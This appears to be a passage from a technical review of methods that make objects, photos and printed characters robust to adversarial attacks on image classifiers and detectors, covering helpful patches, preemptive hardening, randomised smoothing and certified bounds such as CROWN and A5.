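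Averages can also hide rare failures. The usual loss for a classifier is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer. A design that gets a probability of 0.7 in each of 100 viewing conditions has an average loss of 0.36. One that gets 0.99 in 95 conditions and 0.01 in the other five has an average loss of 0.24. An optimiser that minimises average loss would choose the second design, although it fails in five conditions. An attacker who can bring about one of those five will do so.

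Patches also concentrate all the added evidence in one place, which is a weakness. An attacker allowed to cover 5% of the picture could put a sticker exactly over a helpful patch of that size, removing its benefit and adding an adversarial pattern. Salman and colleagues point out that their network can still recognise an object without its patch, whereas a system that relies on a QR code fails if the code is covered. That is an advantage, but an object without its patch is as vulnerable as it was originally. Designers who want more protection have to include attacks in the optimisation, as later work on printed characters and traffic signs does.

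### Borders tested against stickers

In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) tested their patch against attacks but did not use attacks to design it. The patch is a coloured border around the object, like the frame of a road sign, and leaves the symbol visible. It takes up about a fifth of the image.

They start with a blank border and adjust it until a network assigns the border alone to the right class. They then use clean photographs to make an improved copy for each of four networks. To combine the copies, they adjust a single border until features in different parts of the picture vary together much as they do in all four copies. The idea is that different networks may have similar representations of how an object's parts fit together, even if they differ in the details.

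Wang and colleagues tested the borders on CIFAR-10 against adversarial patches, simulated laser beams and 16 kinds of natural damage. The four networks' average accuracy rose from 41% to 61% under adversarial patches, from 82% to 97% under laser light and from 52% to 84% under natural damage.

They also printed borders for three traffic signs and photographed the signs from no more than a metre away. With an adversarial patch on the sign, the network was right in 8 of 27 photographs without a border and 17 of 27 with one. With unadversarial patches made by Salman and colleagues' method, it was also right in 8. The network recognised the sign in only 16 of 27 photographs when there was neither a border nor an attack.

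These results show that borders can resist some attacks, but Wang and colleagues don't describe computing new adversarial patches against the bordered objects. They did run one search that took the borders into account, changing each of 500 pictures step by step until the network gave a different answer. Pictures with borders needed more steps on average, which suggests that the borders make an attacker's work harder. Because the search continued until the answer changed, it doesn't show how many pictures would survive within a fixed attack budget.

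### Helping networks the designer has never seen

A road sign has to work for cars from many manufacturers, and for the software those cars will run in ten years' time. Helpful patterns turn out to be quite specific to the network they were designed for. Wang and colleagues made a border using only VGG-16, an older image-recognition network, and showed it to three others as well. The percentages of correct answers were:

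| Network | Clean, no border | Clean, VGG-16 border | Attacked, no border | Attacked, VGG-16 border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93 | 100 | 20 | 75 |
| ResNet-50 | 95 | 84 | 54 | 27 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 92 | 70 | 44 | 21 |
| MobileNet-V3 | 94 | 78 | 47 | 20 |

The border designed for VGG-16 almost quadrupled that network's accuracy under adversarial patches but roughly halved the accuracy of the other three networks. When each network's border was tested with the other three networks on clean, damaged and attacked images, accuracy fell in 46 of 48 comparisons. A sign optimised for one manufacturer's cars could therefore make other cars less safe. Designing one border for all four networks together removes the conflict between them, and Wang and colleagues report that using more networks in the design also helps with networks that were not included.

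Salman and colleagues did not study transfer between networks, but their vehicle textures may have shown some. They describe using a ResNet-50 to design the textures and a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, to test them. If that description is right, the textures worked on a closely related network for which they had not been optimised.

In *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance*, Si, Li and colleagues (2023) made transfer a main aim. Their example is a pedestrian in a patterned raincoat who wants every passing self-driving car to notice her. Such cars use object detectors, which must draw a box around each object and name it, so the loss has one part for the box's position and another for the class. Si and colleagues place a copy of the patch at the centre of every object of a given class, scaled to half the object's shorter side, and adjust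 the colours to lower both parts of the loss. Where patches overlap, they update only the visible portions.

Patches designed for one detector again transferred poorly to others. In their supplementary material, Si and colleagues show that a patch made for Faster R-CNN didn't work well on SSD, another widely used detector, or vice versa. On three further detectors, the Faster R-CNN patches gave small gains and the SSD patches did much worse. Si and colleagues then updated a single patch using the two detectors in turn. This patch improved results on both, and on all three of the other detectors, which hadn't been used to design it.

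For a physical test, Si and colleagues filmed cups, bottles, laptops and people in four settings, with and without printed patches. They measured detection under frost, which appears to have been a digital effect added to the footage. The patches raised the share of correct detections by about 30 percentage points on average. In one setting, Faster R-CNN detected none of the frosted cups without patches and 41% with them. The gains were much smaller in clear conditions, mainly because the detectors already found most of the objects, and in a few cases the patch made detection slightly worse. Si and colleagues also warn that patched objects might interfere with the detection of others nearby, such as a pedestrian without a patch. They saw no such effect on average, but want more realistic tests.

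None of these experiments involved an attacker. However, Si and colleagues note that when the detector is unknown, designers have a harder task than attackers, because a helpful patch has to get both the box and the class right, while an attack succeeds if it spoils either.

Few new helpful patches seem to have appeared in 2025 and 2026, but attackers have continued to develop the method of designing for several detectors at once. Zhu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimise one attack patch against several detectors, adjusting each detector's weight during the search. They also vary the patch's appearance and geometry as they optimise it so that it keeps working in physical conditions. An attacker with such a patch wouldn't need to know which detector a particular car uses.

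## Images protected before they are sent

The designers of helpful patches optimised them on pictures that nobody had attacked. Moon, An and Song (2022), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, included an attacker in the optimisation, although they hardened digital photographs rather than objects. In their scenario, someone intercepts a photo that a user is uploading to a social network and changes it so that the site's automatic tagging labels it wrongly, perhaps insultingly. The user can make this harder by altering the photo slightly before sending it. An authenticated connection would be simpler, but the case is useful because Moon and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the hardening works and tries to undo it.

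### Finding a safer photo nearby

Moon and colleagues look for an image close to the original whose whole neighbourhood gets the same label:

choose *r* close to *o* to minimise [ max over *a* close to *r* of *L*( *F*(*a*), *F*(*o*) ) ]

Here *o* is the original photo, *r* is the hardened photo and *a* is the attacker's altered version of *r*. The design budget limits the distance from *o* to *r*, and the attack budget limits the distance from *r* to *a*. Moon and colleagues set the two budgets equal.

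The problem has two levels because the designer can't score a candidate *r* without working out the attack on it. The algorithm starts at the original image or a random point near it. A simulated attacker takes 20 small steps that raise the loss. The algorithm then calculates how moving *r* would change the loss at the end of that attack, moves *r* in the direction that lowers it, and pulls back any pixel that exceeds the design budget. It repeats the attack and update 100 times. Since the simulated attacker may miss the worst attack, a low final loss doesn't guarantee that the image is robust.

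The algorithm protects the label *F*(*o*), which is the classifier's prediction, because users rarely label their photos. If the classifier already misclassifies a photo, hardening protects the wrong label. The classifier's accuracy on clean images therefore limits what the method can achieve in practice.

On CIFAR-10, Moon and colleagues let the defender and the attacker each change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Their adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 86.72%. Under AutoAttack, it correctly classified 51.68% of the original photos and 81.70% of the hardened ones, so hardening recovered about 30 of the 35 percentage points lost to the attack. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, hardening raised accuracy under attack from 27.52% to 47.14%. They also trained networks to classify hardened photos, which added about one more point on each dataset.

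Hardening worked best against the kind of attack that the algorithm had simulated, which lowered accuracy on the hardened CIFAR-10 photos only to 86.23%. AutoAttack, which the algorithm had not used, succeeded on another 4.5% of the photos.

### Guessing the discarded original

After hardening a photo, the user deletes the original. Moon and colleagues consider two attackers, both of whom know the classifier completely. The "grey-box" attacker doesn't know that anyone has altered the photo and looks for a misclassified image near the hardened one. The "white-box" attacker also knows the hardening algorithm and its settings, so this attack is adaptive.

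The white-box attacker tries to recover the original by running the hardening algorithm backwards. He starts from the hardened photo, repeatedly adjusts it to make it easier to attack, and then attacks the resulting reconstruction. The reconstruction is fairly accurate if the hardening started from the original, but much worse if it started from a random point nearby. In one test with random starts, about 80% of the reconstructions ended up near the maximum permitted distance from the original.

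The CIFAR-10 network was more accurate against the white-box attacker (86.72%) than against the grey-box attacker (81.70%), even though the white-box attacker knows more. No white-box attack counted as a success, since 86.72% is also the clean accuracy. This is because the scoring requires a grey-box attack to stay within 8/255 of the hardened photo, but a white-box attack to stay within 8/255 of the deleted original, which the attacker has never seen.

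If a colour value is 0.50 in the original photo and 0.53 after hardening, and the budgets are 0.03, the grey-box attacker may choose any value from 0.50 to 0.56. The white-box attacker is limited to values from 0.47 to 0.53, but he doesn't know this range. He can infer only that the original value was between 0.50 and 0.56. The only value within 0.03 of every number in that range is 0.53, so his only safe choice is to leave the value unchanged. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 such values, and a single one outside the limit disqualifies the attack.

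Knowing the method did help the attacker when Moon and colleagues capped the overall size of the change instead of the change to each value. Robust accuracy was 83.56% against the grey-box attacker and 79.48% against the white-box attacker, compared with 71.21% without hardening.

The 86.72% therefore mostly measures how well the original is hidden. An attacker who found the original, perhaps because the user had posted it elsewhere, could attack that rather than the hardened photo, and accuracy would fall to 51.68%, the figure for photos without hardening. If his changes were instead measured from the hardened photo, he could use the grey-box attack, so accuracy could be no higher than 81.70%.

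### The old sign is no secret

The white-box rule has no obvious physical counterpart. The previous design of a hardened road sign is in the published standard and probably still on thousands of poles. A vandal also has no reason to care how much his stickers make the sign differ from the old design, because he just needs the machine to misread it and passers-by to ignore it.

The rule is doubtful even for digital images. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) looked for real threats and found no convincing case in which an attacker's altered version had to be indistinguishable from the original. Attackers often benefit from being less noticeable, but they can accept a more visible change if a subtle one fails.

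Drivers who remember the old sign are unlikely to be suspicious of an attack that strays from it, because nobody remembers a sign to within 8/255 and people ignore plenty of graffiti. Familiarity could even help the attacker. If he covered a hardened sign with a print of the old design, he would undo the hardening completely and most drivers would see nothing odd. He is limited by how much of the sign he can cover without being caught.

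For a physical object, it therefore makes more sense to measure the attack budget from the hardened version, as in the grey-box test. Knowing the design method then gives an attacker little extra power in principle, because the worst sticker depends only on the finished sign and the classifier. It may still help the attacker find that sticker, for instance by revealing which attacks the designer simulated.

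### Certificates from a majority vote

Moon and colleagues also combined their method with randomised smoothing, which can provide certificates for large neural networks. The idea is to make many copies of an image, add different random noise to each, classify them all and take the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the network gives the winning answer with probability *p*, no change of length less than *R* can alter the outcome of the vote, where

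*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 1.28 for a probability of 0.90 and 2.33 for 0.99. With *σ* at 0.25, these values give a certified radius *R* of about 0.32 and 0.58.

The proof covers the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the winning answer with probability *p*, the one most vulnerable to the attacker's change has a flat boundary at right angles to that change. A change of length *d* then lowers the winning answer's probability from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than *R*. For example, if *p* is 0.99 and *σ* is 0.25, the winning answer still has a probability of at least 0.63 after a change of length 0.5.

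Hardening can increase *p* by changing the photo so that its noisy copies agree more often. For CIFAR-10, Moon and colleagues used a *σ* of 0.25 and a required radius of 0.5, so a photo needs about 97.7% of the vote. Hardening raised the share of photos certified with the right answer from 55.58% to 77.95%. For ImageNet, they used a *σ* of 1.0 and a radius of 3.0, which requires 99.87% of the vote, and the share rose from 12.68% to 27.89%.

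The gain looks large even beside more recent work on the classifier alone. In the main comparison in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 is 57.02%. The system that achieved it uses an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The comparison isn't entirely fair because Moon and colleagues could also adjust the test photos, though being able to do so is the advantage of hardening.

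The certificate is centred on the hardened photo, so it holds regardless of what the attacker knows about the method. This makes it much better suited to a public object than the white-box score. However, the certified changes are small. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.5 can shift one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 0.009 each. A sticker that covers 5% of an ImageNet picture and shifts each value there by 0.5 makes a change of length about 43, far beyond the radius of 3.

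Smoothing also works only if whoever runs the classifier cooperates, since the guarantee applies to the vote and not to a single run of the network. Cohen and colleagues could take a quick vote with 100 copies of an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds, but certifying one took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds. The true value of *p* is unknown, so they used a cautious estimate, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) calls even this risk unacceptable where security is critical. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses an approximation to make certification nearly ten times faster. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can also split a quick vote almost evenly, so that the system often declines to answer.

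### Hardening for an unknown network

Moon and colleagues assume that the user has a copy of the site's classifier. Most users don't have one, and they may post the same photo on several sites. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. An accurate network predicts what the photo shows, and a small, adversarially trained network computes how to change it. Neither has to match the site's classifier.

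The method has only two steps. The forward step moves the photo in the direction that lowers the loss, as Salman and colleagues did with their patches. The backward step computes an attack on the photo and moves the photo the opposite way, so if the attack would darken a pixel, the method brightens it. Both steps average the gradient over 20 slightly noisy copies of the photo to avoid quirks of the small network. Hardening a CIFAR-10 photo takes 0.02 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for Moon and colleagues' algorithm.

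Wang, Chang and colleagues tested the photos on ten CIFAR-10 networks that the method had not used. Average accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.0% without hardening, 73.1% with Moon and colleagues' method and 78.3% with the new one. An adapted version of Salman and colleagues' method reached only 62.3%, which supports the suspicion that making an object easier to recognise does little to protect it from attack.

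These gains depend on the target network, though, and all ten networks had been through adversarial training. On an ordinary network with 94.8% clean accuracy, hardening raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 0.4%, and designing the changes with that same network raised it only to 0.6%. Wang, Chang and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks are vulnerable to so many attacks that one small change can't block them all. If the same is true of small changes to road signs, redesigning the signs would do little for cars whose classifiers have not been trained to resist attack.

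### Applying the hardening twice

Wang, Chang and colleagues also devised a simpler way to undo hardening. The attacker hardens the protected photo again, assumes that this changes it roughly as the first round did, and subtracts the change from the protected photo. If the first round raised a colour value from 0.50 to 0.53 and the second raises it to 0.56, the attacker subtracts 0.03 from 0.53 to get back to 0.50. The attacker then attacks the restored photo.

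They tested this on CIFAR-10 with short versions of three methods, giving the attacker the exact network used to design the changes. The table shows the percentage of photos classified correctly.

| Hardening method | No attack | AutoAttack | Reversal, then AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 74.0 | – |
| Salman and colleagues, adapted | 93.1 | 77.1 | 75.1 |
| Moon and colleagues | 92.8 | 80.5 | 73.6 |
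| Wang, Chang and colleagues | 95.9 | 86.3 | 76.2 |

Reversal eliminated the benefit of Moon and colleagues' method and left 2.2 of the 12.3 points gained by the new method. Reversal was much less effective when the attacker had to use a substitute network. Wang, Chang and colleagues therefore recommend that users train a private network and treat it like a secret key, although the networks in their own experiments were public.

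Such a key would be no use for a road sign, since the attacker can look up the old design. But undoing the hardening may not be his best option. Reversal can shift each value by up to 8/255 and the attack that follows by another 8/255, so the result can differ from the hardened photo by up to 16/255. When Wang, Chang and colleagues attacked hardened photos directly with changes of up to 16/255, accuracy fell to 60.3%, compared with 76.2% after reversal, even though they used a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Without hardening, it fell to 38.0%. An attacker limited only by how much he can change the finished object seems better off attacking it directly.

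### Protection by sharpening

*Fast Preemptive Robustification* (Liang and Pun, 2026) presents the newest method, which sharpens the photo with a standard filter and needs no neural network. The filter multiplies each pixel's value by eight, subtracts the values of its eight neighbours, and adds a fraction of the result to the pixel. A pixel of 0.6 surrounded by pixels of 0.5 gives 4.8 − 4.0 = 0.8, so with a fraction of 0.1 it becomes 0.68. Flat areas don't change because the result there is zero.

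Moon and colleagues had already noticed that their hardened images had crisper outlines and more vivid colours when they raised the budgets. Liang and Pun looked for the reason by averaging attacks on the same picture across ten networks. The average attack pointed partly in the opposite direction to sharpening, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means no relation and −1 means exactly opposite. For unrelated patterns in a picture of this size, the magnitude would typically be below 0.01. The link is real but modest, because the sharpening direction accounts for only about 4% of the attack's squared length.

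They then tested sharpened pictures against attacks developed on one network and used on others. Sharpening lowered the success rate of attacks aimed at any wrong answer by 12.7 percentage points on average. For attacks aimed at one specific wrong answer, the rate fell from 10.7% to 4.1%. At the strongest setting, accuracy on unattacked pictures changed by about 1.5%, and the benefit remained after JPEG compression. On adversarially trained networks, the success rate fell less, from 12.1% to 10.3%.

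These results are difficult to compare with those of the earlier methods because sharpening has no limit per pixel. At the edge between a dark area of 0.2 and a bright one of 0.8, the strongest setting raises the bright side to 1, a change of 0.2, which is more than three times the largest attack budget in the tests. Liang and Pun report no attacks by someone who knows the target network, and none by someone who first blurs the picture to undo the sharpening. The filter is public and has no secret key, so a rough reversal should be easy.

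## Character shapes with a certificate

Moon and colleagues simulated attacks while hardening a photo, but AutoAttack found others that worked. Frosio and Kautz replace the simulated attack with a calculation that covers every attack within the budget. Their method, A5 ("Adversarial Augmentation Against Adversarial Attacks"), changes an image or a printed character until the calculation proves that the classifier will read it correctly. They describe A5 as the first certified defence of this kind, although Moon and colleagues had already obtained certificates for hardened photos with randomised smoothing. A5's certificates hold for a single run of the network because they don't depend on a random vote.

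Most of the experiments use handwritten digits and small photographs, but in one, Frosio and Kautz redesigned 62 printed characters. That experiment is the closest modern counterpart to FE-Schrift.

### Boxes around every attack

A search for attacks can miss one that works. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the example of a handwritten 8. A standard search, with 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, found no change of up to 0.1 per pixel that fooled their small network. An exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the 8 as a 2.

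Interval bound propagation avoids searching by following ranges of values through the network instead of single images. If an attacker can shift each pixel by up to *ε*, the range for each pixel runs from *ε* below its value to *ε* above it. A typical layer first computes weighted sums of its inputs. The range of each sum follows from the midpoints and half-widths of the input ranges, where *W* stands for the weights, |*W*| for their sizes without the sign, and *b* for a constant:

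new midpoint = *W* × old midpoint + *b*

new half-width = |*W*| × old half-width

The layer then usually applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Applying ReLU to both ends of the old range gives the new one. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

The two-pixel sign discussed earlier had a classifier that was just one weighted sum. Adding a small hidden layer makes it behave more like a real network:

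*h*₁ = ReLU(*p* − *q*)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*p* + *q* − 1)

margin = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂

The margin is the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one, so a positive margin means a correct answer. For the original design (0.6, 0.5), both hidden values and the margin are 0.1. If the attacker can shift each pixel by up to 0.1, *p* can range from 0.5 to 0.7 and *q* from 0.4 to 0.6. Both *p* − *q* and *p* + *q* − 1 then range from −0.1 to 0.3, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ range from 0 to 0.3. The lowest margin consistent with these ranges is 2 × 0 − 0.3 = −0.3.

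The true worst case is −0.2, which the attacker reaches by raising *q* to 0.6 and leaving *p* unchanged. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂, and no single image produces both. *h*₂ reaches 0.3 only when the image is (0.7, 0.6), where *h*₁ is 0.1.

For the design (0.8, 0.3), the margin is 0.9. Under attack, *p* − *q* ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, while *h*₂ still ranges from 0 to 0.3. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is below the true worst case of 0.5. Because the bound is positive, no attack within the budget can change the answer, and the design has a certificate. If the bound were negative, we could not tell whether such an attack exists.

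The worst attack takes 0.3 from the original design and 0.4 from the new one, so the designer has to recalculate the worst case for each candidate, which wasn't necessary with the earlier classifier.

In a deep network, the overestimate grows from layer to layer, and after ordinary training the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues included the bounds in the training loss, so that training also tightens the bounds. They raised the attack size slowly from zero, because training on the full attack from the start is unstable. For handwritten digits and changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, they cut the certified error from 19.32%, the best earlier result, to 8.05%. The method did much worse on larger problems. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with changes of just 1/255, the certified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

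### Straight lines instead of boxes

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. The method tracks how the hidden values depend on the same pixels. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, one above and one below. The margin is then never lower than a weighted sum of the pixels, whose worst case is easy to find.

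If the input to a ReLU can't change sign, the line is exact. Otherwise the upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line passes through zero with a slope of either 0 or 1, whichever fits more closely. For the design (0.8, 0.3), *p* − *q* is always positive, so *h*₁ is exactly *p* − *q*. The upper line for *h*₂ is 0.75 × (*p* + *q* − 1) + 0.075. Substituting both gives

margin ≥ 1.25*p* − 2.75*q* + 0.675

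The right-hand side is smallest when the attacker chooses *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.4, which gives 0.45. This is much closer to the true value of 0.5 than the interval bound is.

| Design | Margin | True worst case | Interval bound | CROWN bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.35 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

For the original design, CROWN's bound is the looser of the two because its lower line, with slope 1, allows values of *h*₁ down to −0.1, although a ReLU's output is never negative. A slope of 0.375 would have given a bound of −0.225.

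CROWN's bound is still more useful to someone trying to improve the original design. The lowest possible value of *h*₁ is zero there and stays at zero if the designer raises *p* or lowers *q* slightly, so the interval bound doesn't show that more contrast between the pixels would help. The designer can raise the interval bound only by darkening both pixels to shrink *h*₂. That leads to about (0.45, 0.35), where the bound reaches zero and stops improving. CROWN's bound rises as *p* rises and *q* falls, which leads towards (0.8, 0.3). Starting with a small attack also solves the problem. If the attacker can shift each pixel by only 0.04, *p* − *q* stays positive and more contrast raises the interval bound too.

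CROWN takes a lot of computation because it needs the range of every hidden unit before it can draw the lines, and it computes each range with a separate backward calculation. Zhang, Weng and colleagues needed about a minute to certify one image on a network of more than 10,000 units, whereas training requires bounds for hundreds of thousands of images.

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) combined the two methods into CROWN-IBP. It finds the ranges of the hidden units with intervals and uses CROWN's lines only for the final calculation, from the scores back to the pixels. The extra computation grows with the number of classes, so 62 characters add roughly 62 ordinary runs of the network. In the two-pixel network, CROWN-IBP and CROWN give the same bounds because intervals are exact for the first layer's sums. On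 handwritten digits with changes of 0.3, CROWN-IBP reduced the certified error from 8.21% to 7.02%.

More elaborate bounds aren't always tighter in real networks either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a digit classifier with interval bounds, which gave a certified error of 10.68%. CROWN's more elaborate bounds gave 65.26% for the same network and the same attacks. Both figures are valid, since each is the share of digits that one method could not certify. A certified error therefore depends partly on whether the network was trained for the kind of proof used to check it.

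### From a bound to a loss

Frosio and Kautz use CROWN-IBP bounds to adjust the input. For each wrong class *j*, let *m*ⱼ be the lowest score the right class could get under attack minus the highest score that class *j* could get. Their worst-case loss is

*E* = ln(1 + sum over all wrong classes of e^(−*m*ⱼ))

This is the usual training loss for classifiers, with bounds in place of the actual scores. If *E* is below ln 2, about 0.69, every *m*ⱼ is positive and the image has a certificate. With the interval bounds from the two-pixel example, *E* falls from 0.85 for the original design to 0.55 for the new one.

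The optimiser also has to stay within the design budget, *ε*_D. Moon and colleagues let it overshoot and then pulled the pixels back. Frosio and Kautz instead write the change to each pixel as

*δ* = 2*ε*_D × (1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) − 0.5)

and let the optimiser choose *z*. The fraction in the middle is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If *z* is 0, the pixel doesn't change. If *z* is 2, it changes by 76% of the budget, and no value of *z* can take it over the limit.

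A5 has several versions. A5/O optimises *z* separately for every image and requires the correct class. A5/R trains a small second network, the robustifier, to produce *z* from the image alone, so that a camera could harden its pictures before sending them. A5/RC trains the robustifier and the classifier together. The table shows certified errors for handwritten digits, with both the attack budget and the design budget at 0.3. The columns differ in the attack size the classifier was originally trained to withstand.

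| Hardening | Not trained to resist attack | Trained for 0.1 | Trained for 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 9.98% |
| A5/O | 100% | 100% | 3.40% |
| A5/R | 100% | 100% | 1.99% |
| A5/RC | 88.66% | 1.38% | 1.59% |

Hardening helped a lot if the classifier could already resist attacks of the right size. For an ordinary classifier it produced no certificates, even when Frosio and Kautz reduced the attack to 0.1 and raised the design budget to 0.4. Training the two networks together failed. The error on unattacked digits was 88.66%, about what a classifier would get by answering "1" every time, so the same 88.66% in the last row isn't an improvement.

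The attacks suggest that the ordinary classifier's weakness is real, although a certified error of 100% could also result from loose bounds alone. With changes of 0.1, AutoAttack fooled this classifier on 89% of the original digits. Hardening the digits with the largest design budget reduced that to 86% with A5/O and 76% with A5/R. Frosio and Kautz explain that robust training creates wide regions in which the classifier's output stays the same, and hardening moves an image towards the middle of one. An ordinary classifier has few regions wide enough. This fits with Wang, Chang and colleagues' results for ordinary networks.

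A5/R did better than A5/O in the last column, which is odd because the robustifier isn't given the digit's label. Frosio and Kautz suspect that optimising each image step by step sometimes follows misleading gradients. The robustifier also uses more of its budget. On CIFAR-10, it changed nearly every colour value by almost the maximum, while A5/O changed many by much less.

Knowing the right class makes a bigger difference on harder problems. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Frosio and Kautz allowed an attack of 1/255 and hardening of 16/255. A5/O lowered the ordinary error from 75.33% to 18.14% and the certified error from 84.80% to 25.08%. A5/RC, which doesn't use the class of the photo it is hardening, lowered them only to 71.50% and 78.54%. A5/O had found patterns specific to each class, which in effect encoded the right class in the picture. Frosio and Kautz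 say that A5/O has no direct practical use. If the right class is unknown, the classifier has to predict it before the step-by-step optimisation can run, which they consider hardly usable in practice. A font designer, however, knows which letter he is drawing and only has to optimise it once.

### Letters seen through a simulated camera

In their character experiment, Frosio and Kautz wanted letters that would remain recognisable after both scanning and an attack on the scan. Their classifier takes colour images of 128 by 128 pixels and assigns each to one of 62 characters (capital letters, small letters and digits).

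The acquisition model turns a clean drawing of a character into something like a scan. It crops the picture by up to 5 pixels, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, distorts the perspective, slightly varies the brightness, contrast and colour, and adds blur and random noise. At its strongest, the noise has a standard deviation of 25/255, or about 0.1, the same size as the attack in the final test. An ordinary classifier classifies noisy images well but still gets no certificates against the attack.

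In each round, the computer draws a few characters, passes them through the simulated camera with random settings, and computes the worst-case loss for the resulting pictures. Every step of the simulation has a known rate of change, so the computer can work back through the classifier's bounds, the blur and the distortion to find how each pixel of the drawing affects the loss. It then adjusts the drawing and starts again with new random settings. Salman and colleagues optimised their patches in much the same way, but they minimised the loss without any attack, whereas A5 minimises a bound on the loss under the worst attack, averaged over many captures.

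A5/P changes only the shapes of the characters and leaves the classifier's weights fixed. A5/PC changes both together. The P stands for "physical", although Frosio and Kautz didn't print any of the characters.

Frosio and Kautz set the design budget to 1, so any pixel could change from black to white or back. The loss doesn't reward shapes that people can still read. They describe the resulting changes as slight, but they report no test with human readers. Even a slight change could matter in a typeface that has to distinguish a capital I from a small l, or an O from a zero. FE-Schrift's designer had to redraw his zero because people could mistake it for an 8.

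### Better letters or more training?

The table gives the results for an attack of 0.1 per pixel, along with the last stage of training in each case. Training for the CROWN-IBP classifier starts from the ordinary classifier, and training for both versions of A5 starts from a CROWN-IBP classifier.

| Method | Error | Certified error | Last stage of training | Attack size in that stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
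| Ordinary training | 0.89% | 100% | 1,666 batches of 672 | none |
| CROWN-IBP | 3.85% | 13.85% | 2,500 batches of 128 | rising from 0 to 0.2 |
| A5/P | 3.08% | 11.84% | 25,000 batches of 6, characters only | 0.125 |
| A5/PC | 0.73% | 4.20% | 105,000 batches of 6, characters and classifier | 0.125 |

Robust training of the classifier reduced the certified error the most, from 100% to 13.85%, but led to about four times as many ordinary mistakes. Changing only the shapes of the characters then lowered the certified error by two percentage points. Changing the shapes and the classifier together lowered it by nearly ten points and also removed the extra ordinary mistakes.

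The characters can't be credited with all ten points, because A5/PC also trained the classifier for 105,000 more batches, after an initial 2,500 batches of robust training. The new batches were smaller, so they contained only about twice as many pictures in total, but the classifier's weights were updated many more times. The size of the simulated attack also changed. A fair comparison would require a fourth result, for a classifier given the same extra training with the original characters, which Frosio and Kautz don't report.

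They did run that comparison on CIFAR-10 photographs. The certified errors for an attack of 8/255 were:

| Classifier | Photos not hardened | Hardened by up to 8/255 | Hardened by up to 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.11% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| Trained further | 70.63% | 59.49% | 45.55% |

Further training without hardening made the certified error slightly worse. Training helped only when the photos changed too, and helped most when they could change a lot. If the characters behaved the same way, much of the improvement from A5/PC came from letting the shapes and the classifier adapt to each other.

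There is reason to doubt that they did. CROWN-IBP's developers had trained and published the CIFAR-10 classifier themselves. Frosio and Kautz trained the character classifier themselves, quite briefly, and it may have had more to gain from extra training. Undertrained baselines seem to be common in this field. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several methods systematically and often beat the results that the methods' developers had published. They argue that comparing one setting of each method is misleading, because each method can trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and they recommend comparing the whole range of trade-offs. The character experiment used a single setting for each method.

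The attack size used in training also affects this trade-off. The CROWN-IBP character classifier was trained against attacks of up to 0.2, twice the size used in the test. On handwritten digits with a test attack of 0.1, classifiers trained against attacks of 0.2 instead of 0.1 had a higher ordinary error (1.32% instead of 0.92%) but a lower certified error (2.60% instead of 5.41%). So the larger training attack may explain part of the character classifier's 3.85% ordinary error, but probably not its 13.85% certified error.

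The best supported conclusion is that new shapes alone give a small gain for a classifier that is already robust, and that a designer who also controls the classifier can do much better.

### Pictures, not characters

Frosio and Kautz write that attackers can succeed against the A5/PC characters in only 4.20% of cases. This figure is an upper limit because it includes the 0.73% of pictures that the classifier misread without any attack, and some pictures for which the proof failed although no attack exists. Frosio and Kautz report no AutoAttack results for the characters, so the true share could lie anywhere between 0.73% and 4.20%.

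Each proof covers a single picture, with its own angle, blur and noise. The 4.20% is an average over random captures, which is a much weaker guarantee than the one for AprilTags.

The camera captures were also simulated; the conference slides for *Adversarial Augmentation against Adversarial Attacks (A5)* label them "after imaging with camera (simulated)". A designer could print the characters, photograph them and run the same calculation on the photographs, which would at least show whether the certificates still hold with real ink and a real lens.

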